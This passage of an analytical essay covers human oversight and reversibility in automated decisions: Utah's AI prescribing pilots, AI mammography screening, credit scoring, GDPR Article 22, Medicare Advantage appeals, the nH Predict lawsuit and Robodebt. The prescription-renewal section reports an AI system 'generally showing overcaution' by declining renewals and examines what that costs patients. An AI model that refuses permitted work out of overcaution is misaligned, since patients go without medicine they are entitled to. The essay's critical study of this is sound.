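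Nolla also has a good chance of catching its errors. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician, according to the company's medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the invoice formula, the check-ins raise the detection rate *d*, and the limited list keeps the loss *L* low. Both safeguards work less well if the patient's problem isn't acne, and someone who needs different treatment could lose several weeks. Acne that the cream fails to control can also leave permanent scars.

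Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system would be hard to fit within the exemption for decision support because it analyses photos and issues treatment directly to patients.

### Low irreversibility or accumulated evidence?

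The companies also offer evidence. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, and its adviser cited over 10,000 earlier test cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

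That 91% would fail Legion's 98% threshold, but a disagreement isn't always an error by the AI. Utah officials report in slides that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. A physician and an AI system can also agree on the wrong answer. The figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

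The amount of evidence needed to end advance review by a physician depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches half of all errors. If a wrong acne cream does $100 of harm on average, reviewing every prescription is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above 20%. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner does $10,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.2%. By the rule of thumb from the second section, Nolla would need about 15 error-free cases to justify ending advance review, and Doctronic would need about 1,500. The dollar figures are invented, but the hundredfold difference in harm is plausible.

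On these figures, most of the loosening for acne is justified because treatment decisions are easy to reverse. A hundred patients are enough to show that the system isn't terrible, though not that it is excellent, and this weaker evidence may be enough for a short list of creams. Blood thinners require much stronger evidence, and 250 prescriptions per group would still be too few. Doctronic could collect the rest during its second phase, when physicians review every renewal soon after the system issues it. The physicians could then reach many patients before those patients had taken more than a few tablets.

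Monthly sampling is a much weaker safeguard than reviewing every renewal. If physicians check 10% of renewals at the end of each month, they miss nine errors in ten, and the average patient whose renewal they do check has already been taking the drug for about 15 days. For a blood thinner, continuing to review every renewal would be safer.

Utah now treats groups of drugs separately but requires the same number of cases from each. A better rule would require more cases for groups in which errors do more lasting harm, and perhaps fewer for vitamins. The state already varies its requirements this way when it decides which drugs to allow.

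Utah has also made the relaxation of physician review reversible in its new-prescription pilots. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume approving every prescription in advance. This limits how many people a newly discovered fault can hurt, but it can't help the patient whose injury revealed the fault. That patient can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Until the state objected, Doctronic's terms had capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which would have done very little for a patient with an irreversible injury.

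### False alarms and missed cancers

In breast cancer screening, a false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed cancer. After a false alarm, a woman comes back for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which usually show within weeks that she doesn't have cancer, though the wait can be frightening. If the screening misses a cancer, nobody orders further tests, and the cancer may keep growing until the woman notices a symptom or attends her next screening, which in Sweden is usually 18 months to two years later.

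The Swedish MASAI trial measured both missed cancers and false alarms. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading Without AI in the MASAI Study* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones.

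| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Women without cancer who were correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings. They include ones that the radiologists missed and fast-growing cancers that weren't yet visible. They are the best available measure of the error that can't be undone. There were 12% fewer of them with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and that upper limit was just low enough to meet the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

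The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, at about 15 per 1,000 women without cancer, so the hospitals didn't find more cancers simply by recalling more healthy women. The trial's interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

A strict reversibility rule might have prevented the trial from assigning fewer readers to mammograms that the AI system rated low-risk. Such a rule would put the most human effort into confirming that a mammogram is clear, because a mistake there goes unnoticed. The evidence suggests that the AI system identified low-risk images well enough to make the reduction safe. The trial also sent doubtful cases to more people, as Chow's rule recommends, but at least one radiologist read every image.

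Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Follow-up tests don't prevent unnecessary treatment in those cases, because the biopsy confirms that the cancer is real, and the woman may then have surgery she didn't need. The trial's two-year follow-up can't show how often this happened, but the possibility means that finding more cancers isn't automatically the reversible choice.

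### When delay does the lasting damage

Delaying a prescription renewal can also harm the patient. A speaker quoted by Medical Economics (2026) points out that patients whose blood pressure medicine runs out three weeks before the next available appointment may skip doses and raise their risk of a stroke. The clinic can renew the prescription later, but that won't undo a stroke. An insurer can cause a similar delay by refusing to pay for a treatment.

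Utah's officials give this argument considerable weight. Their May memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The problem is serious, but faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since many people miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug.

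The same reasoning affected how much information the state required. Requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record would have made the medical board's concerns easier to meet, because a record can show falling kidney function or a drug that another doctor has stopped. Officials considered requiring either the record or a free telehealth appointment, but decided that Doctronic should recommend these and let patients decline, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might struggle to supply a record. A strict requirement would have prevented some bad renewals but left some patients without their medicine.

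The state's slides describe the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Whether it is good depends on what happens to the 28% of patients for whom the system doesn't recommend renewal. Overcaution does little harm if a physician reviews the case within an hour, but it can do lasting harm if the patient gives up or waits until the pills run out. Doctronic proposes measuring the time from a request until the prescription reaches the pharmacy, which leaves out everyone whose prescription never gets there. The state could ask how many of these patients ran out of medicine, and for how long.

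Blood thinners are the hardest case because wrongly renewing or refusing them can cause irreversible harm. Renewing one for a patient who is bleeding can be fatal, and so can leaving a patient at high risk of clots without one. Under the May proposal, the system couldn't renew the drug without current laboratory results, even if the patient had two tablets left and no signs of bleeding. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. For a patient with no warning signs, a few days' supply would usually be safer than a 90-day renewal or a refusal, because it would give a physician time to see the test results before deciding on a longer renewal.

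## Automated credit decisions

A lender can find out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only by making the loan, whereas a doctor can often find out what happened to a patient who went without a treatment. The lender therefore learns about many of its wrong approvals but almost none of its wrong refusals, even though it could reverse a refusal in minutes.

### Scores, cut-offs and the middle band

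An automated lender starts by estimating the chance that an applicant will default, or fail to repay. Its model uses data such as income, existing debts and past repayments, and usually expresses the result as a score. The simplest system approves everyone on one side of a cut-off and refuses everyone on the other. A system with two cut-offs sends applicants in between to an underwriter, an employee who examines the file and may ask for more documents.

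Suppose a €10,000 loan earns the lender €800 if the borrower repays and costs it €5,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending breaks even when the chance of default, p, satisfies

p × 5,000 = (1 − p) × 800

which gives a cut-off of 13.8%. An underwriter costs €60 per file and corrects one in ten of the machine's mistakes, either by stopping a loan that would have defaulted or by approving someone who would have repaid. For simplicity, assume the underwriter never overturns a correct answer. Below the cut-off, a review is then worth 0.1 × p × 5,000 to the lender, which exceeds €60 when p is above 12%. Above the cut-off, it is worth 0.1 × (1 − p) × 800, which exceeds €60 when p is below 25%.

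| Case | Chance of default at which a review is worth €60 |
|---|---|
| €10,000 loan | 12% to 25% |
| €20,000 loan, with profit and loss doubled | 6% to 62.5% |
| €10,000 loan, also counting a €2,000 loss to each applicant wrongly refused | 12% to 79% |

As under Chow's rule, the band covers the doubtful cases around the cut-off. It widens with the size of the loan because more money is at risk for the same €60. The third loan is the same size as the first, but the lender also counts what a wrong refusal costs the applicant, so far more refusals are worth reviewing.

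Lenders measure reversibility, but mainly for themselves. Banks estimate "loss given default", the share of a debt that they won't recover if the borrower stops paying. This share is usually lower for a mortgage than for a holiday loan, because the bank can sell the house. None of the laws discussed below requires lenders to make a similar estimate for the applicant, or to set the middle band by it. Two people with the same score who want the same amount can therefore get the same automatic refusal, even if one is refinancing and can try again next month while the other has to pay a seller by Friday.

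### What each side can undo

A lender can reverse a mortgage refusal, but the seller may have accepted another offer by then. The applicant may also have paid for a survey that is useless for any other house. They can often apply to another lender, perhaps at a higher interest rate. In the United States, each formal application can stay on a person's credit report for up to two years, though it usually has little effect on their score.

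An approval is easy to withdraw until the lender pays out the money. After that, the borrower usually spends it, and the contract normally lets them repay over months or years. If they default, the lender can sell any collateral or pursue the debt, which is slow and seldom recovers everything.

Borrowers also have little time to cancel. EU law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most consumer loans, but they must return the money with interest. US law allows three business days for some loans secured on a home, but not for a loan to buy one. The first instalment is often due about a month after the payout, so both periods can end before the borrower has missed a payment. A default can then stay on a US credit report for seven years, making it harder to borrow or rent a home.

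Lending differs from Canada's automated work permit system, which can approve applicants but never refuse them. An ineligible worker who gets a permit is usually better off, at least at first. A borrower who gets a loan they can't afford may lose their savings and their home. If a lender automated every approval and had people review only the refusals, no person would review the loans that put those borrowers at risk.

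### Errors that leave no trace

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes cases where a decision determines whether anyone can observe its result. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't see whether that person would have returned for trial. Similarly, a lender who refuses an applicant can't see whether that person would have repaid the loan.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the €10,000 loan. The model approves 700 and estimates a 30% chance of default for each of the other 300, so the lender refuses them. The estimate is correct for 200 of them. The other 100 recently moved to the country and have no credit history there, and their true chance of default is 6%.

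| Group | Would repay | Would default | Lender's result if it lent | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 approved | 665 | 35 | +€357,000 | 35 defaults |
| 200 correctly refused | 140 | 60 | −€188,000 | Nothing |
| 100 wrongly refused | 94 | 6 | +€45,200 | Nothing |

Most people in the second group would have repaid, but refusing them still makes financial sense for the lender because the 60 defaults would cost more than the 140 good loans would earn. Refusing the newcomers harms both sides. The lender loses €45,200 and never finds out, because its records show a 5% default rate, which looks like a success.

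If the model had instead underestimated the newcomers' risk, the lender would have approved them, and their defaults would have exposed the error within a year or two. Data on past loans can therefore show that a model underestimates risk, but they provide very little evidence when it overestimates risk. Next year's version will learn from the same 700 borrowers and probably refuse newcomers again.

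The detection rate for wrongful refusals is therefore close to zero. The invoice formula then gives an expected harm of almost the whole loss, however quickly the lender could reverse its decision.

The rate is slightly above zero because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency's records may show that they repaid. But another lender had some reason to accept them, so they may not be typical. The records also contain no such evidence about people whom every lender refused, who probably suffered most from mistaken refusals.

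Lakkaraju and colleagues show how researchers can also get some evidence from differences between strict and lenient decision-makers. If a lender assigns similar files to human underwriters at random, the lenient ones will approve people whom the strict ones would have refused, and the lender can see whether those people repay. A lender that replaces all its underwriters with one model loses this evidence, even if the model is better than the average underwriter.

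### Guessing the missing outcomes, or testing them

Lenders can try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which means they estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the model's training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes one such method, which first filters the refused applicants and then repeatedly draws random samples from those who remain. A fairly simple model labels the applicants it is most confident about as good or bad risks, and the method deliberately adds more bad risks than good ones to the training data. The lender then trains a different kind of model on the enlarged data. Using two kinds of model makes the second less likely to amplify the first one's bias.

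The labels that reject inference gives to rejected applicants are still predictions. If the company has never lent to a newcomer, the labelling model has to base its predictions about newcomers on other people, such as locals with short credit histories. When those locals are riskier than the newcomers, reject inference adds the original overestimate of newcomers' risk to the training data as though it were an observation.

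*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) finds little empirical evidence for the value of reject inference. The best test would compare a model corrected by reject inference with an uncorrected one on a sample of accepted and refused applicants, with real repayment records for both. Lenders rarely have such a sample, so the paper proposes another measure, "kickout", based on whether the existing borrowers the corrected model would have turned away were the ones who defaulted. This measure uses only outcomes the lender already has, so it can't show whether anyone the corrected model newly accepts would repay.

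A lender can test the model's risk estimate directly by lending to some people below the cut-off. Suppose the lender in the example approves 20 newcomers chosen at random. If the model is right about them, the lender should expect six defaults and a loss of €18,800. If their true risk is 6%, the lender should expect about one default and a profit of about €9,000, and can then lend to the rest. Even this small test can distinguish the two risks fairly well, because two or fewer defaults would occur about 88% of the time if the risk is 6%, but less than 4% of the time if it is 30%.

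In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman reported an experiment of this kind with a South African lender that charged about 200% a year. They randomly selected some of the applicants whom the lender had narrowly refused and encouraged loan officers to approve them. Those selected did better than the rest on a range of outcomes, including keeping a job and having enough to eat. There was also some evidence that the lender profited from the loans.

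The result suggests that the cut-off had been too strict for both sides, even at a very high interest rate. But the experiment covered small, short loans to people who had only just missed the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about people far below the cut-off or about mortgages.

Testing also puts borrowers at risk. If the model was right about the newcomers, six of the 20 end up with a debt they can't repay so that the lender can learn. The lender could start with €1,000 loans, which do less lasting damage, although people who repay €1,000 may still struggle with €10,000. It could also agree beforehand not to pursue test borrowers who default. That would make the experiment more reversible for them, but might make them less likely to repay.

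### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law relies on telling applicants why a lender refused them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal is an "adverse action", so the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

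If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy. The applicant can dispute mistakes, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate.

These notices make one kind of error, false information in a credit report, easier to detect. Someone whose report contains a stranger's unpaid loan will probably recognise the mistake when the lender gives "delinquent accounts" as the reason. When a newcomer is told "insufficient credit history", the reason is true but the model's prediction based on it is wrong, and neither the applicant nor the lender can see that error in one person's file.

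The notice doesn't suspend the refusal or entitle the applicant to a new decision from a person. If the lender takes 30 days to send it and the credit agency takes another 30 to correct the report, the applicant can reapply after two months. That may be soon enough to refinance a mortgage but is usually too late to buy a particular house.

Comparing decisions across many applicants can reveal errors that don't show up in a single notice. Regulation B has traditionally covered "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation. This would give lenders less reason to look for groups that their models wrongly refuse, though the proposal wasn't aimed at the notice requirements.

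### Article 22 and the two court rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

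Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that Article 22 of the GDPR normally requires a person to take part before the decision, but under its exceptions the applicant gets human review only on request. A lender that relies on the contract exception can therefore replace review before the decision with review afterwards for applicants who ask.

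Reversibility plays a small part in whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities list a "prolonged or permanent impact" among the signs that a decision affects someone significantly. But once the article applies, it doesn't require more careful review of a refusal that the applicant can't recover from.

The Court of Justice clarified the article in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

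Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, explains that the ruling also settled a long dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so companies must justify an automated decision even if nobody objects. Mike argues that review by someone who has no criteria for interpreting a score, or no authority to depart from it, doesn't satisfy Article 22 either.

The ruling helps applicants reverse wrong decisions because many lenders may use the same score. A bank that overrules a wrong score gives the applicant one loan, while a correction by SCHUFA improves the applicant's chances with every lender that uses it. The bank may also be unable to explain a score that another company calculated, so a right that applied only to the bank could leave the applicant without an explanation.

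In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

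Sweden's data protection authority had already applied a similar standard to the bank Klarna. It fined Klarna in March 2022 because, among other failings, the bank's privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always led to refusal. As Mike notes, such explanations are meant to let people contest decisions.

These explanations have the same weakness as the American notices. If the lender tells the newcomer that three years of local credit history would have changed the decision, the explanation may be accurate and useful for planning. But it doesn't reveal that people like the newcomer repay 94% of the time, because the lender doesn't know that.

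The EU's AI Act also classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud, and will require human oversight of them from December 2027. Under a revised consumer credit directive, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 November 2026, applicants can ask a person to explain the assessment and review the decision whenever the assessment involves automated processing. A lender therefore can't avoid this duty by having an employee sign off on the result. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, for which a missed deadline is often most costly.

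### Loosening the rules in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal is separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

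Member states' governments have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, proposed keeping the prohibition but clarifying when automation is "necessary" for a contract. If automation counted as necessary only when no human could make the decision, lenders could hardly ever use the exception, because bank employees can decide on loans themselves. The draft in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from May, would let a lender automate a decision that a human could also make. Where several automated methods work equally well, the lender should use the less intrusive one.

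The change is smaller than critics feared, but it matters for credit because it would make it easier for lenders to refuse applicants first and involve a person later. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a final text.

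According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Lenders can now automate significant decisions more freely, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

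The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). On 31 March it published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation until 29 May (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, 2026).

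The new British rules make review after the decision the normal safeguard for most automated refusals. This would be reasonable if applicants could recognise a wrong refusal and obtain a review before they lost the house. The selective labels problem makes it doubtful that they can recognise one, and whether the review comes in time depends on how fast the lender responds. A review that takes three weeks may satisfy the applicant's right to human intervention and still come too late to save the purchase.

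### Full automation or a human underwriter

Lenders and their supporters argue that machines are faster, cheaper and more consistent. The US lending platform Upstart reported in 2025 that it had fully automated more than 90% of its loans. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster et al., 2019) found that technology-based US lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than others, without higher default rates. Speed can make a refusal more reversible, because an applicant who is refused in ten minutes still has time to try another lender. If a careful review takes two weeks, the house may be sold before even an approval arrives.

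There is also experimental evidence that algorithms can choose loans better than people. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports on a car lender that randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to machine or human underwriting. The machine's loans earned about 10% more profit and had fewer defaults. This is strong evidence about the loans the company made, but it doesn't show which method wrongly refused fewer people, because profit on completed loans excludes applicants who never got one.

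Consumer advocates want a person involved because an applicant may have circumstances that the model doesn't cover, such as a late payment caused by a bank's mistake. They also object to making the applicant ask for that involvement. Mike similarly argues that if people had to object before they got any protection under the GDPR, the burden would fall most on those least able to bear it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

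The same document shows that full automation is still unusual in British finance. In 2024, 75% of financial firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The ICO lists credit scoring among the uses with a potentially high impact. The figures don't measure how often the people involved change an answer. Many firms describe their systems as "decision support", a term that could cover anything from a full review to a signature.

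Human underwriters, like the model, get no data on whether the people they refused would have repaid, so twenty years of experience may confirm a prejudice instead of correcting it. A second underwriter who reviews a sample of refusals can find a wrong income figure in the file, but has no data on repayment either. If both underwriters distrust newcomers, their agreement is poor evidence that newcomers are a bad risk.

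Lenders can still measure part of the catch rate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, written for EU institutions, suggests recording error detection and override rates, sampling both positive and negative outcomes, and testing operators with simulated anomalies. A lender could plant 50 files in which the system has confused two people with the same name, and count how many its underwriters catch. If they catch 10, the catch rate for that kind of mistake is 20%. This test needs no repayment data, but it covers only errors that somebody thought to plant.

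A lender could keep automated decisions fast and use its underwriters better by asking applicants when they need the money. Every applicant would get an automated decision immediately. If the lender refused a loan for a house purchase with a close deadline, an underwriter would review the refusal that day without waiting for a request. Someone refinancing could ask for a review later. In the earlier example, reviewing an applicant with a 30% estimated risk is worth €56 to the lender and costs €60, so the lender has no reason to do it. Counting the applicant's possible €2,000 loss raises the value to €196, but the lender doesn't bear that loss and probably won't count it unless a regulator requires it to. Even then, same-day review would mostly catch errors in the file, and the lender would still need test loans to learn that it was wrong about the newcomers.

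## Insurance and benefit decisions that can be appealed

The right to contest a credit refusal helps only the applicants who use it. In one large part of US health insurance, where refusals can also be contested, patients and doctors appealed about one refusal in nine in 2024 and won four-fifths of those appeals, overturning about 9% of all refusals. Australia's government refunded or cancelled hundreds of thousands of debts from an automated scheme called Robodebt, but only years after it had started collecting them.

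### How many refusals patients overturn

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In 2024, about 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage plans, which are Medicare plans run by private insurers. Almost all of these plans require prior authorisation for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a nursing facility stay, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives it. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the published figures don't show which refusals it influenced.

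The table uses 2024 figures from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests decided** | 52.8 million | |
| **Refused in full or in part** | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| **Appealed** | About 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| **Overturned in full or in part** | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

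Patients therefore overturned 9.3% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). An insurer could truthfully say that every patient can appeal and that most appeals succeed, even though more than 90% of refusals stood.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the standard (non-urgent) refusals that patients appealed. The 2024 figure covers more insurers and includes urgent requests, so the difference doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. The insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the share of all refusals overturned in 2025. A proposed federal rule would require them to publish those numbers.

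### Patients who don't appeal

We can't conclude that about 80% of the other 3.6 million refusals were wrong too unless the patients who appealed were a random sample. Doctors probably appeal more often when they have strong evidence, and may drop a request if a cheaper treatment would do. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or confused, and the refusals they received could be wrong more often than average.

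Winning an appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the doctor may have left out a document the first time.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, which overturned about 5% of all the ambulance refusals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 63.9% of those appeals, which overturned about 1%. The success rate of appeals is therefore not enough to show how often refusals are reversed.

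The next table shows how much depends on the unappealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, assuming that an appealed refusal was wrong if the appeal succeeded and right if it failed.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Total wrong refusals | Share of wrong refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 million | 100% |
| 10% | 0.7 million | 51% |
| 30% | 1.5 million | 26% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

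The last column is an upper limit on the detection rate in the invoice formula, since some patients win their appeals too late to benefit. The available data are compatible with any value from 11.5% to 100%. An insurer could narrow this range by asking independent doctors to re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Two families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over care that patients need within days. They allege that UnitedHealth used predictions from nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to cut off care it had agreed to cover. The tool compares a patient recovering from an illness or injury with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

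Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

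The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these refusals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only the few refusals that patients challenged, though many people have repeated it as a "90% error rate". If both figures are right, appeals overturned fewer than two in every 1,000 refusals.

Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, employees could have extended some stays only by shortening others. Either way, such a target would make human review much less useful, because a reviewer who kept finding the tool's predictions too short would risk their own job.

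The court hasn't decided whether any of these allegations are true. The judge held that federal law overrides several of the families' state-law claims but let them pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The law firm note *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore win by showing that UnitedHealth broke this promise, without proving how often the tool was wrong.

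In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, as reported in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) still calls the case a "putative" class action, meaning the court hasn't yet agreed to let the families represent other patients. On September 1, the same judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the families until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

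The lawsuit has lasted more than three times as long as the care Lokken's family paid for. Ordinary appeals are much faster but can still be too slow. Medicare Advantage insurers generally have 30 days to decide a standard appeal about care a patient hasn't yet received, which is longer than Lokken's 19 days of covered rehabilitation. They have 72 hours for urgent appeals. When coverage for a nursing facility is about to end, patients can ask an independent reviewer for a quick decision, but they normally have to ask by noon on the day before coverage ends.

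A patient who stays in the facility during the appeal may have to pay for those days if the appeal fails. Families who can't take that risk may bring the patient home. If the appeal then succeeds, the insurer will pay for more rehabilitation, but the patient may already have lost strength they won't regain. Insurers must publish how long they take to make their first decisions (typically about a day), but not how long patients wait for a successful appeal.

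### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

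The law based benefits on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, so this averaging could create a debt for a person who had declared everything correctly. Suppose someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 in each. They then find work and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half of the year, without claiming benefits. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system concludes that this person was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while unemployed. It then demands A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty. The person owes nothing. (The income and benefit figures are invented, but the penalty was real.)

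This was a common situation. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. According to ANU Reporter, he found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, and that many people were on benefits for only part of a year.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

The department had compared these records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to investigate. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department raised the debt unless the recipient could show that it was wrong. After the scheme moved online in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

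The Royal Commission's findings, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), include many reasons why recipients couldn't easily do this:

- The department asked about income from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.
- It wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts that they might no longer check.
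- Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.
- Some people confirmed their annual income, as the letter asked, without any warning that the system would then average it.
- The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

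Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because averaging alone couldn't prove that they owed anything. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily learn about them. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero. It hoped to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging, so that it could keep collecting other people's debts.

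In November 2019, more than three years after the online launch, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had been apparent since the beginning of 2017.

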